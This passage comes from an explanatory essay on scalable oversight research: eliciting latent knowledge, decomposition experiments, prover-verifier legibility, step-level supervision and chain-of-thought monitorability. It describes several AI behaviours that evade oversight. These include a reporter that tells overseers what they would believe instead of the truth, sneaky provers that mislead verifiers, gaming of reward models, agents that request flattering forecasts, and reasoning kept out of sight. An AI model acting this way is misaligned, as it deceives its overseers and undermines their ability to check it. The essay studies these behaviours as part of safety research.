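log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all labelled photographs

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability she gives to the correct label y when she looks at photograph x and assumes the instructions are true. People can't make these judgments millions of times, so models learn to predict them.

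Suppose people give the description of a wolf-like dog a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in 100,000. In base-10 logarithms, these priors add −2 and −5 to the two scores, so the description scores 3 higher if both explain the labels equally well. A rule that fits the labels much better can still overcome that lead. If the snow rule made each of 1,000 correct labels 1 per cent more probable than the description does, for example 0.808 instead of 0.8, its score would rise by 4.3 and it would overtake the description.

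Once the search has chosen Z, people use its instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, including some of huskies on grass. A final network learns from those labels and labels the rest. Because its training sample comes from the same collection as the photographs it will label, the network never has to generalise from snow to grass, which people already did when they read the instructions.

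For harder subjects, Z might have to be a library too large for anyone to read. Amplification or debate would then help a person find the relevant pages and work out what they imply. Christiano suggested that if the text ran to trillions of words, another model could produce any part of it on request. Amplification therefore remains part of the plan, but it only has to use and judge what the search finds instead of discovering everything itself.

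Competitiveness is again the difficulty. Developers have efficient methods for finding a network that fits the data. Imitative generalisation requires a search over texts instead, which is much harder, though Christiano wanted it to be nearly as easy. The resulting predictions also have to be at least as good as an ordinary network's, but some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Barnes thought people would probably learn dog breeds faster from examples than from descriptions, and it is much less clear how to write instructions that would help a person predict how a protein folds.

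Z could instead be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Someone who couldn't see the photographs could still label them by checking which parts were active. The notes would have to be right, but a note that called the snow detector a husky detector would work equally well on the labelled photographs. A person might catch the mistake by noticing that ears and fur had no effect on the detector. But nobody knows how to write notes that would let people use everything a large network has learned.

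Christiano was more optimistic after this proposal than he had been a month earlier. He thought it had turned a philosophical difficulty into a set of engineering problems, though he warned that one of these problems could still make the method uncompetitive.

### The diamond and the camera

By the end of 2021 Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its researchers had found a case that imitative generalisation couldn't handle. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to a picture people like. Some of these actions may protect the diamond, but others may let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond.

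If the predictor's output correctly matches what a hacked camera will show, the hacking must affect its calculations somewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions, to reveal such information. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter could answer the simple cases correctly. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. They agree whenever the person is right. If a thief fools the camera so well that no person could tell, the translator reports the theft, while the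 simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Amplification should help here, because better-informed people are harder to fool. But Christiano and colleagues found that it could still fail, even if amplification and debate worked as well as anyone could hope and AI assistants honestly helped people do science much faster. Ordinary training finds whatever patterns predict the data, while science produces ideas that people understand. There is no reason why both should need the same amount of computation to learn the same thing. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of ARC's contest for solutions, describes this as a gap between what training and human-comprehensible inquiry can achieve with similar resources.

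Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, and assistants would need another 1,000 to teach people everything it uses. With 1,100 units, a developer could in principle do both. But Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than unaligned training. With 110 units, people would learn only part of what the predictor uses. A reporter that simulated these better-informed people would pass every test they could set, but would still miss a theft that relied on the rest. Without the competitiveness requirement, this objection to amplification would be much weaker.

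Imitative generalisation might find a better theory within the budget, but people might not be able to use it. The best way to predict the video might not involve diamonds or robbers, just as a simulation made of atoms has no separate entry for Alice. People would then be able to predict the video very well but have no way to ask about the diamond. *Ontology identification* is the problem of matching the concepts in such a model to human ones, and it is the central obstacle in the ELK report.

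The report's other proposals try to make the human simulator harder to learn than the translator. A developer could favour simple reporters, for example, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs. Suppose that model takes a million parameters, while a translator takes one for every 1,000 in the predictor. If the predictor has 100 million parameters, the translator needs only 100,000 and is simpler than the simulator. But if the predictor has 10 billion, the translator needs 10 million and the simulator is simpler, so a method that worked in every early test could fail as models grew.

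Penalising computation looked more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano had suggested something similar in 2020, because a model that finds the truth and then selects what to say does more work than one that only reports the truth. A commenter doubted that this would save much, since an honest model also has to select the facts its listener would find relevant. In the 2021 analysis, the penalty fails if predicting human beliefs is easy enough, though the researchers left open whether cleverly chosen training questions could make it hard.

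Christiano and colleagues rejected a method as soon as they could describe one plausible AI that would defeat it. This is a good way to find weaknesses before anyone builds the AI, but it doesn't measure how often real models would behave like human simulators. Honest reporting might be easy in practice. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a solution to the worst case exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

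### Could the trade-off be unavoidable?

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubted that any of these repairs could fully succeed. In a review of Christiano's 2020 argument, she wrote that safety and performance probably trade off inherently. If so, a method for unlocking inaccessible information would either create a new way to attack the system or add a new performance penalty.

She traced the penalty to the fact that these systems pursue human goals indirectly. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can use everything it knows to work out how to make more of them. Imitative amplification works out what a person would come up with after thinking about a problem for some time, and debate works out what would convince a judge. Both are stand-ins for what people want, and using a stand-in loses some performance even if the system never exploits the difference.

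That describes imitative amplification well, but it less clearly applies to a direct translator, which would use the predictor's own knowledge and might add little computation. Kosoy offered no proof that every method must have a substantial penalty, and ARC had no method that avoided one. If she is right, Christiano's ideal of an aligned system with no penalty is unattainable, but a system with a small penalty could still meet his looser standards.

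She herself hoped for a period in which people had deployed aligned superhuman AI and nobody had yet deployed unaligned AI powerful enough to transform the world. People could use that time to set up defences, which would make a moderate penalty tolerable. But someone would first have to secure the period through a lead or an agreement, and Christiano wanted competitive methods so that safety wouldn't depend on either.

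### The problem in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center's contest brought in many partial ideas. One honourable mention in *ELK prize results* (2022) compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers differ. But answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

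The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried to avoid translation altogether. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a way to detect when a model makes a prediction for an unusual reason. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If it predicts the same picture because someone has tampered with the camera, it should compute that prediction differently. A detector could flag the difference without anyone understanding the tampering. It would need a workable definition of the "reason" for a network's output, and it would have to avoid flagging every harmless novelty, since a safe system that keeps stopping isn't competitive either.

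More recent work on oversight has made progress on related problems. Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, can cope with a flaw that nobody can find, but an honest debater must still connect its claim to something a person can judge. Knowledge that a model can use but can't connect in this way remains inaccessible. The worst-case version of ELK appears to be unsolved, and nobody has measured how much of an advantage inaccessible knowledge would give an unaligned rival.

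The idea of searching for readable instructions now has a more modest use. Developers can improve a language model by optimising its prompt, the text that tells it what to do, without changing the network's parameters. In June 2026 a commenter discussing *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* linked back to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Both methods put what they learn into text that people can inspect, but an optimised prompt also relies on everything the network has already learned, which nobody can read.

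## What did decomposition cost in early experiments?

The 2018 amplification experiment used a program in place of a person, so it couldn't show how much people lose by splitting up real questions. Over the next six years, researchers tried decomposition on film reviews, novels and quiz questions, first with people and then with language models. Some counted hours of human work and others counted right answers, so their results can't be combined into a single figure.

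### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's first experiments used human workers. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained on LessWrong that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to test whether methods like amplification and debate were viable. Workers solved parts of a question in Ought's original design, but judged parts of an argument in the trial described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020).

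An expert read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. She had to be at least 90 per cent confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, she then argued for it with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert picked out quotations that undermined each step.

The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. Ought rejected a claim if the judges found even one bad step.

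| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time, so the improvement is modest. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and the judges accepted very few of them, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones.

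After seeing the results, Ought chose which of the judges' estimates to use for each step and how high that estimate had to be. The last row uses nearly the lowest estimate and a pass mark of 23 per cent. With the middle estimate and a pass mark of 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent. The choice mattered because people who saw the same step often disagreed widely about it.

The trial had other weaknesses. Ought's staff wrote the claims, knew what the trial was for, and picked claims that suited a short argument. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Judges accepted only one more true claim in the version with subclaims than in the version with quotations alone, and some judges in the subclaim version could read up to 600 characters instead of 400. The trial therefore can't show that splitting an argument further helped.

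Some mistakes happened because a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters from a review that might run to 5,000. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but these clues were scattered. True claims failed for a similar reason when a reviewer praised a film through a long description of its scenes, without saying in any one sentence that it was good.

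Ought measured only how often the combined verdict agreed with an expert who had read the whole review. It reported no timings and had no comparison group who read the review and judged the same claims. The 49 arguments with subclaims took 1,552 judgements, or about 32 for each claim, though one person could have read the review in a few minutes. A working system might need fewer, since Ought collected extra judgements to smooth out disagreement, but the trial gave no evidence that human decomposition took little effort.

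Ought ended its account with plans for deeper trees and, eventually, arguments about whole collections of books. It then turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise papers. A reader of Evans's announcement asked what had happened, and what it implied for alignment methods that rely on factored cognition. The trial doesn't settle that, because its results were too unstable to count as a success or a failure.

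A likely reason for the change is that language models had become good enough to replace the workers. By 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun were proposing to give the small steps to neural networks. A research assistant would let Ought try this on questions that people actually wanted answered.

### Summarising a book without reading it

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Christiano and Leike managed the team at OpenAI. The method is a simple form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program splits up the task.

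The program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary remained. To make up for some of the missing context, the model could see its summaries of earlier parts of the book. People trained it by writing summaries for single steps, and later by choosing the better of two model-written summaries. They had to read only the text for that step.

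Decomposing the task saved a great deal of human time. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to summarise it, which together was more than 50 times as long as one step took. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time needed to give 100,000 pieces of feedback on single steps, people could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

The saving is good evidence that decomposition can reduce the time people spend on oversight, but the 50-to-one ratio compares time per example, and one summary of a whole book may teach a model more than one summary of a passage. Wu and colleagues didn't test this by training an end-to-end model, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and they thought simple methods would probably fail. The ratio also depends on each reader writing only one summary per book. A reader could write several, though the team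 found it hard to get distinct ones.

To test the finished system, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries, and scored the model's summaries and each other's out of 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average.

Some of the faults came directly from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Many summaries read like lists of events. A clue in a mystery may seem too minor to include until the ending reveals its importance, and resentment that builds slowly may never be prominent enough in one chapter to reach the final summary.

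Mistakes also accumulated from level to level. People compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it, so once the model had described the dance as a proposal, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single step.

Training on the upper levels should have helped with this, but models trained only on the first small branch of the tree did about as well. The last model the team trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and they had no good explanation.

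A second test gives some idea of how much detail the summaries kept. Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.6 on a measure of overlap in wording with the correct answers. The best earlier system, which could look up passages in the original text, scored 32.0 with far fewer parameters. Wu and colleagues hadn't trained their summariser for this task, so the comparison is harsh, but it illustrates the advantage of access to the original text.

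The team also left out distillation, which would have meant training a single model to go straight from book to summary, so every summary needed more than 200 calls to the model. Distillation would have saved little computation when summarising a new book, because most of the computation went on reading the passages, and a single model would have to read the book too. It saved far more in the bus example, where the question was short and all the work was in the reasoning.

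Using a smaller model on single passages, the team compared training on written summaries alone (imitation) with training on a mixture of written summaries and choices between two summaries (approval). A mixture of 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 written summaries, even though making a choice took people about a third as long as writing a summary. With half as much data, the two approaches were about equal. This fits Hubinger's suggestion that approval could make training more efficient, at least once the model was already fairly good.

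### Answering subquestions separately

By 2023, language models could both split questions into parts and answer them. They also did better on many questions if they first wrote out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. Reading this reasoning is an easy way to oversee a model if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. One of the questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes a subquestion about each band and answers it, in one continuous text. In *factored decomposition*, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context where it can't see the original question, the same restriction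 Ought placed on human workers. It then combines the answers (1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore).

The researchers used an early version of Anthropic's Claude and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests. They checked faithfulness partly by inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning, letting it continue from there, and seeing whether its final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it may not have depended on the written reasoning. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how often the model chose it without mentioning the suggestion.

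| Method | Right answers | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions, no written reasoning | 79.7% | not applicable | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

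Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about five questions out of 1,200, which could easily be chance. Answering the subquestions separately, called factored decomposition, lowered it by 4.2 points, or about 50 more wrong answers. A chain of thought gained 6.3 points over answering directly, and factored decomposition kept only a third of that gain.

The loss therefore seems to come from isolating the subquestions rather than from splitting the question. But isolation also protected the model from the user's suggestion, since it answered subquestions such as when Paramore formed without any sign of which answer the user wanted. Chain-of-thought decomposition lacked this protection and did worse on that test than ordinary chain of thought. Showing the model more context to recover the lost accuracy would probably remove some of the protection too.

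The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret. A model that corrects the mistake will also keep its original answer, so a low figure doesn't always mean the reasoning is unfaithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used several measures for this reason, and acknowledged that none of them could reveal the model's actual reasoning.

Training the model to decompose questions might narrow the accuracy gap, since the researchers only gave it instructions and examples. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, and then asked them again without fixing them. But training might also improve an ordinary chain of thought. The accuracy figures also leave out the computation needed to answer each subquestion in a separate call.

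### A tax on readable answers

An overseer can also ask a model to make its answer easy to check, without telling it how to divide the problem. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy this loses on grade-school maths problems.

Researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution were slower and less accurate than they had been with solutions the model wrote before this training.

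The alternative was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, sometimes with correct solutions (the helpful role) and sometimes with wrong ones (the sneaky role). After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest misleading solutions.

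By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate, and people could check its solutions as well as they could at the start. But it was less accurate than the model trained only to give right answers. Kirchner and colleagues, who include Leike, call this gap a *legibility tax*. It is a performance tax in Leike's sense.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the game produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the two had equal power, the prover became accurate but was still hard to read, perhaps because it could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. The researchers couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause in either case. If the pattern is real, training a model to satisfy a strong overseer won't necessarily make its answers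 clear to a weaker one, such as a person in a hurry.

The tax may also be smaller than the experiment suggests, as Kirchner and colleagues noted. The prover had to use the same text both to solve the problem and to explain the solution, whereas a person can work on scrap paper and then write out a clean proof. The researchers suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

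*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested that suggestion by training a "translator" to turn a fixed solver's work into something checkable. Accuracy didn't fall, but the improvement in readability was a qualitative judgement, and the study didn't include tests with people. The translator also has to run for every solution that someone wants to check. The developer would therefore use more computation instead of accepting more wrong answers, which many customers would prefer.

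Both experiments used problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed those answers to decide which solutions to reward, so they couldn't have trained a planner for the bus network this way. They also never required the model to break problems into parts, so their result is evidence about how much performance is lost by making answers readable in general, not by using trees of questions.

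### Marking every step

Closer supervision doesn't always make a model worse. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that supervising each step of a model's reasoning can work better than supervising only the result, even when only the final answer counts.

Researchers had a model from the GPT-4 family write many solutions to each of a set of difficult maths problems, and trained two reward models to pick the best one. The first was trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer. The second was trained on people's ratings of each step as good, bad or neutral, up to the first mistake. The solutions picked by the second model were correct for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, and its lead over the first grew as there were more solutions to choose from.

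The step-by-step model also did better on recent exams, which the models couldn't have seen. Here each method chose from 100 solutions per question. The last column shows the result of taking the most common answer.

| Exam | Reward model trained on final answers | Reward model trained on steps | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
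| Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Maths competitions | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All 234 questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage to how much the model can learn from each kind of feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so the model learns little about what to avoid from being told only that an answer is wrong. If the first bad step is marked, the model learns exactly where the reasoning failed.

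The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison between them was unfair. The researchers repeated it with smaller models that all learned from the same solutions, using the large step-by-step model in place of human markers. Step-by-step feedback gave better results at every amount of data tested. In 2022, Uesato and others found that the two kinds of feedback gave similar results on easier problems, but they used much less step-by-step feedback.

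Lightman and colleagues described their result as a "negative alignment tax", since the method they considered safer also performed better. That is true of performance, but the method needed a lot of human work. The training set contained about 800,000 human marks on solution steps, whereas a computer could check the final answers automatically. If each mark took ten seconds, the marking would take more than 2,200 hours. Choosing which solutions to mark made the process about 2.6 times as efficient in the smaller experiments, but this still left a lot of human work that a rival using final answers could avoid.

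The experiment also differs from iterated amplification because the markers could see the whole problem, the solution so far and the correct final answer, so they had the context that Ought's judges lacked. The result supports giving feedback on reasoning as well as on results, but it doesn't show that people can divide the reasoning among workers who each see a small part.

Lightman and colleagues also did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Picking the best of 100 solutions takes 100 calls for every question. Training against the reward model would avoid this repeated sampling, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step-by-step reward models bring back the opportunities for gaming that automatic checks of final answers had removed.

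Later researchers reduced the need for human markers. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that use none, including one that rates a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This method counts a step as good if it leads to good results, whether or not a person would endorse it. The benefit of avoiding human marking may also be limited to familiar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-by-step reward models usually do poorly on maths harder than the two standard problem sets.

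### Which results bear on the requirement?

The question-decomposition and legibility experiments bear most directly on performance competitiveness, because each compared similar models with and without a restriction meant to make them easier to oversee. In both, the restricted models performed worse, but neither experiment used the strongest possible unrestricted model for comparison. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave their model no special training in either kind of reasoning, and Kirchner and colleagues tested only easy maths.

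The book and step-marking experiments give more evidence about training competitiveness, but their results differ. Decomposition took less human time than spending 13 hours reading and summarising a book, while marking steps took more than an automatic check, which required no human time. A rival wouldn't have such a check for the tasks that iterated amplification is meant for.

Some of the losses were probably due to the limits of the models of the time. GPT-3 could read only a few pages at once, so Wu and colleagues had to cut books into small pieces whether or not that helped with oversight. A model that can read a whole chapter wouldn't mistake the dance for a proposal. The poorly written subquestions may also be a weakness of one early model.

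The loss of context is harder to dismiss as a weakness of old models, because it also affected people. Ought's judges could read well, but they accepted the claim about high-school activists because the evidence against it was in a part of the review they didn't see. More capable workers can make better use of the text they're given, but they still can't use evidence they weren't shown.

None of these experiments tested Christiano's falling-share standard. Wu and colleagues used two sizes of model for whole books, but both used decomposition, so neither could be compared with a method that didn't. Leike proposed expressing lost accuracy as extra computation, but the experiments didn't do this either. For the quiz questions, that would mean giving factored decomposition more computation until it reached 86 per cent, which might never happen.

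## Have end-to-end reasoning models settled the question?

The model in the quiz-question experiment wrote out its reasoning because the researchers asked it to. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and these *reasoning models* include the most capable systems on sale. Nobody tells them how to split up a problem, so their success is the best large-scale evidence so far on whether end-to-end training beats decomposition by people.

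### Learning to reason from the answer alone

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. Researchers call this limit the model's *depth*, and even the best models can't solve a complex problem within it (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Models get further by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back and continuing from there.

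Suppose a developer gives a model a maths problem with a known answer and has it write eight attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so nobody has to read the working. If three are right, training makes text like those three attempts more likely and text like the other five less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model has learned habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a sum or dropping a method that isn't working. It often learns to write much more, because longer working often helps.

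The model may well divide the problem into parts, but it chooses parts that led to right answers in training, and a person might not have chosen or endorsed them. Unlike distillation, this training doesn't teach the model to answer directly, so it writes out its reasoning again for every customer, just as AlphaGo Zero kept searching after it was trained.

### A one-sided test

In 2017, a commenter on Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo Zero predicted that unrestricted training would win by a wide margin. As the commenter would have expected, the leading developers have since relied heavily on rewarding results wherever a computer can check them, and the models have improved very quickly.

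It isn't a proper test of his prediction, though, because nobody ran the restricted method for comparison. No laboratory is known to have trained a frontier model by full iterated amplification. Laboratories keep many details of their training secret, so the lack of a report is only moderate evidence that none has. But Anthropic still listed repeated, AI-assisted oversight as an open problem in 2025, which suggests it didn't have a finished version.

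The developers' choice therefore shows that rewarding results was easier and worked well, but not how far behind iterated amplification would have been, so nobody can yet say whether the commenter was too pessimistic.

Reasoning models have also had their clearest successes in subjects such as maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions like the transit plan, which have no answer key. Skills learned on maths may carry over to such questions, and the better they do, the less developers need amplification to produce capable models. They would still need to find out whether a transit plan was good or only sounded good.

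At least one researcher who still finds iterated amplification useful for explaining safety no longer defends its efficiency. In a forum discussion about handing alignment research over to AI, he used it to show how each generation of systems might safely train the next. He conceded that his version was probably very suboptimal and that he didn't expect safety to scale efficiently that way. He had chosen it because it was simple to talk about. He expected developers instead to train on huge numbers of automatically generated tasks with checkable answers, add a little training with assisted human oversight at the end, and leave it to later AI systems to find something more efficient.

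That is roughly the efficient arrangement in which only a small share of training examples needs decomposition. It also depends heavily on good behaviour carrying over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and his critic in the discussion asked why we should expect that. Neither had measurements. The critic also argued that people with three months each can't in general do what one person can do in six, even by taking turns, because each can pass on only what fits into her notes. Yudkowsky made a very similar argument about workers with one day each.

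### One model or a team, on the same budget

Experiments on language models have since tested a version of that argument. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a result in information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single model can read, and M the messages that members of a team pass to one another. The team writes M on the basis of C, so

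I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In the bus example, a scheduler who has the whole timetable has at least as much information as one who has only her colleagues' notes about it.

The inequality assumes that the single reader makes perfect use of what it reads, which real models don't, especially with long or messy material. It also leaves out computation. A model of limited ability can get better answers by doing more work on the same information, such as by consulting copies of itself. So only an experiment can show which arrangement is better on a given budget.

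Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as identifying a film's director and then finding where that director was born. In the *pipeline*, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn, and a final call combined their results. In the *parallel* version, which is closest to Ought's design, workers handled separate subtasks at the same time. The table shows averages across four models and two sets of questions.

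| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single model | Pipeline | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The teams did better than the single model with 100 tokens, when no model had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single model had the highest average, though debate had almost caught up by 10,000. The pipeline was still slightly less accurate with 10,000 tokens than the single model with 500, so on Leike's measure even 20 times the token limit didn't recover the lost accuracy. The ratio of tokens actually used is smaller, because the models didn't have to reach their limits.

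The researchers examined the errors of one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the harder set. Only the pipeline was right on 72 questions, and only the single model was right on 124. The pipeline considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single model. This sometimes turned up an answer the single model had missed, but more often the pipeline drifted away from the question.

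Splitting the work did help when the text was badly corrupted. In a test with one model, the researchers replaced some words with random ones. The model did better on its own when they replaced 30 per cent of the words, but the pipeline did clearly better at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences to otherwise clean text didn't give the pipeline an advantage.

The kind of task matters even more. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single models with four kinds of team on tasks that involve many steps of tool use. The table shows four of their six tests, with the best kind of team on each.

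| Task | Single model | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Everyday office work | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The financial questions divide into parts that separate agents can research, but the Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single model looked up the recipe, laid out the blocks and built it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to build the wall, though only the building was necessary.

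Kim and colleagues capped the total number of rounds but not tokens, and the kind of team that won on finance had a coordination overhead of 285 per cent, so some of that win may come from extra computation. They also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single model succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this holds for newer models, decomposition will keep its advantage only on tasks the best models still usually fail. But the threshold is rough, because their statistical model explained only 37 per cent of the variation in results.

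Many earlier claims for teams compared them with a single quick answer, which makes teams look better than they are. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from another group's data, in which single answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time and a debate among five copies raised this to 71.5 per cent. But a vote on the five copies' answers from before the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time and took less computation, so the debate made the group less accurate.

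Across nine published studies, teams of models were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that could make several attempts or use a similar budget. The nine include the studies by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues, so the average doesn't independently confirm their findings. In a new experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each debater a different part of the evidence, a setup in which exchanging messages should help most. The debaters still did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. This was one small test with one model, but the result is discouraging for any method whose workers each see only part of a problem.

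These comparisons are stricter than iterated amplification requires, because a team can lose on an equal computing budget and still be good enough to train the next model. Competitiveness, though, depends on what else the developer could have done with the same computation. If longer reasoning or voting produces better training examples, a rival will use those methods, and a developer who insists on decomposition will end up with a weaker model. On tasks like the financial analysis, however, decomposition may be the best available way to produce training examples.

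### Delegation without the safety argument

AI companies have built delegation into their products despite these results. A main model breaks up a job, writes instructions for *subagents* (often copies of itself), and combines their reports. Anthropic described such a research system in 2025, and Tran and Kiela note that the company attributed much of the advantage to extra computation. Customers will evidently pay for a slow tree of model calls when it gives a better answer.

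This looks like H and her helpers, but the safety argument for human-style decomposition depends on starting with a trustworthy system and having a person, or a model that imitates her, choose the subquestions in every round.

A developer who trains delegation for performance has neither. Suppose a main agent is rewarded when its bus plan scores well. It might learn to ask a subagent for the passenger forecast that best supports the plan, because such forecasts raise the score. Training would reinforce this instruction even though a person reading it might object. The subagents also learned their skills end to end, so the tree doesn't start from a trusted system. And if the developer trains all the agents together, they may rely on messages that work well between them but mean little to a reader, as Stuhlmüller and Byun feared would happen to jointly trained networks.

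Checks within the team aren't enough. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew 17-fold when agents worked independently and only about fourfold when a central agent reviewed their work. Review improves reliability, but a reviewer trained to raise the team's score looks for mistakes that lower it, and the flattering forecast raises it.

People can at least inspect instructions written in plain language. A developer could also reward the main agent for asking questions that people approve of, regardless of the final score. That would restore some of the safety argument, but the agent might perform worse without the questions that would most improve its score. Even then, the critic in the forum discussion would object that safe parts don't necessarily add up to a safe whole.

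### The price of readable thoughts

People can also oversee a single model by reading its written reasoning. *Monitorability* is how well someone can identify particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the readability of reasoning into *legibility*, whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. A model could write three perfectly legible lines but have poor coverage because it did the rest of its reasoning unseen.

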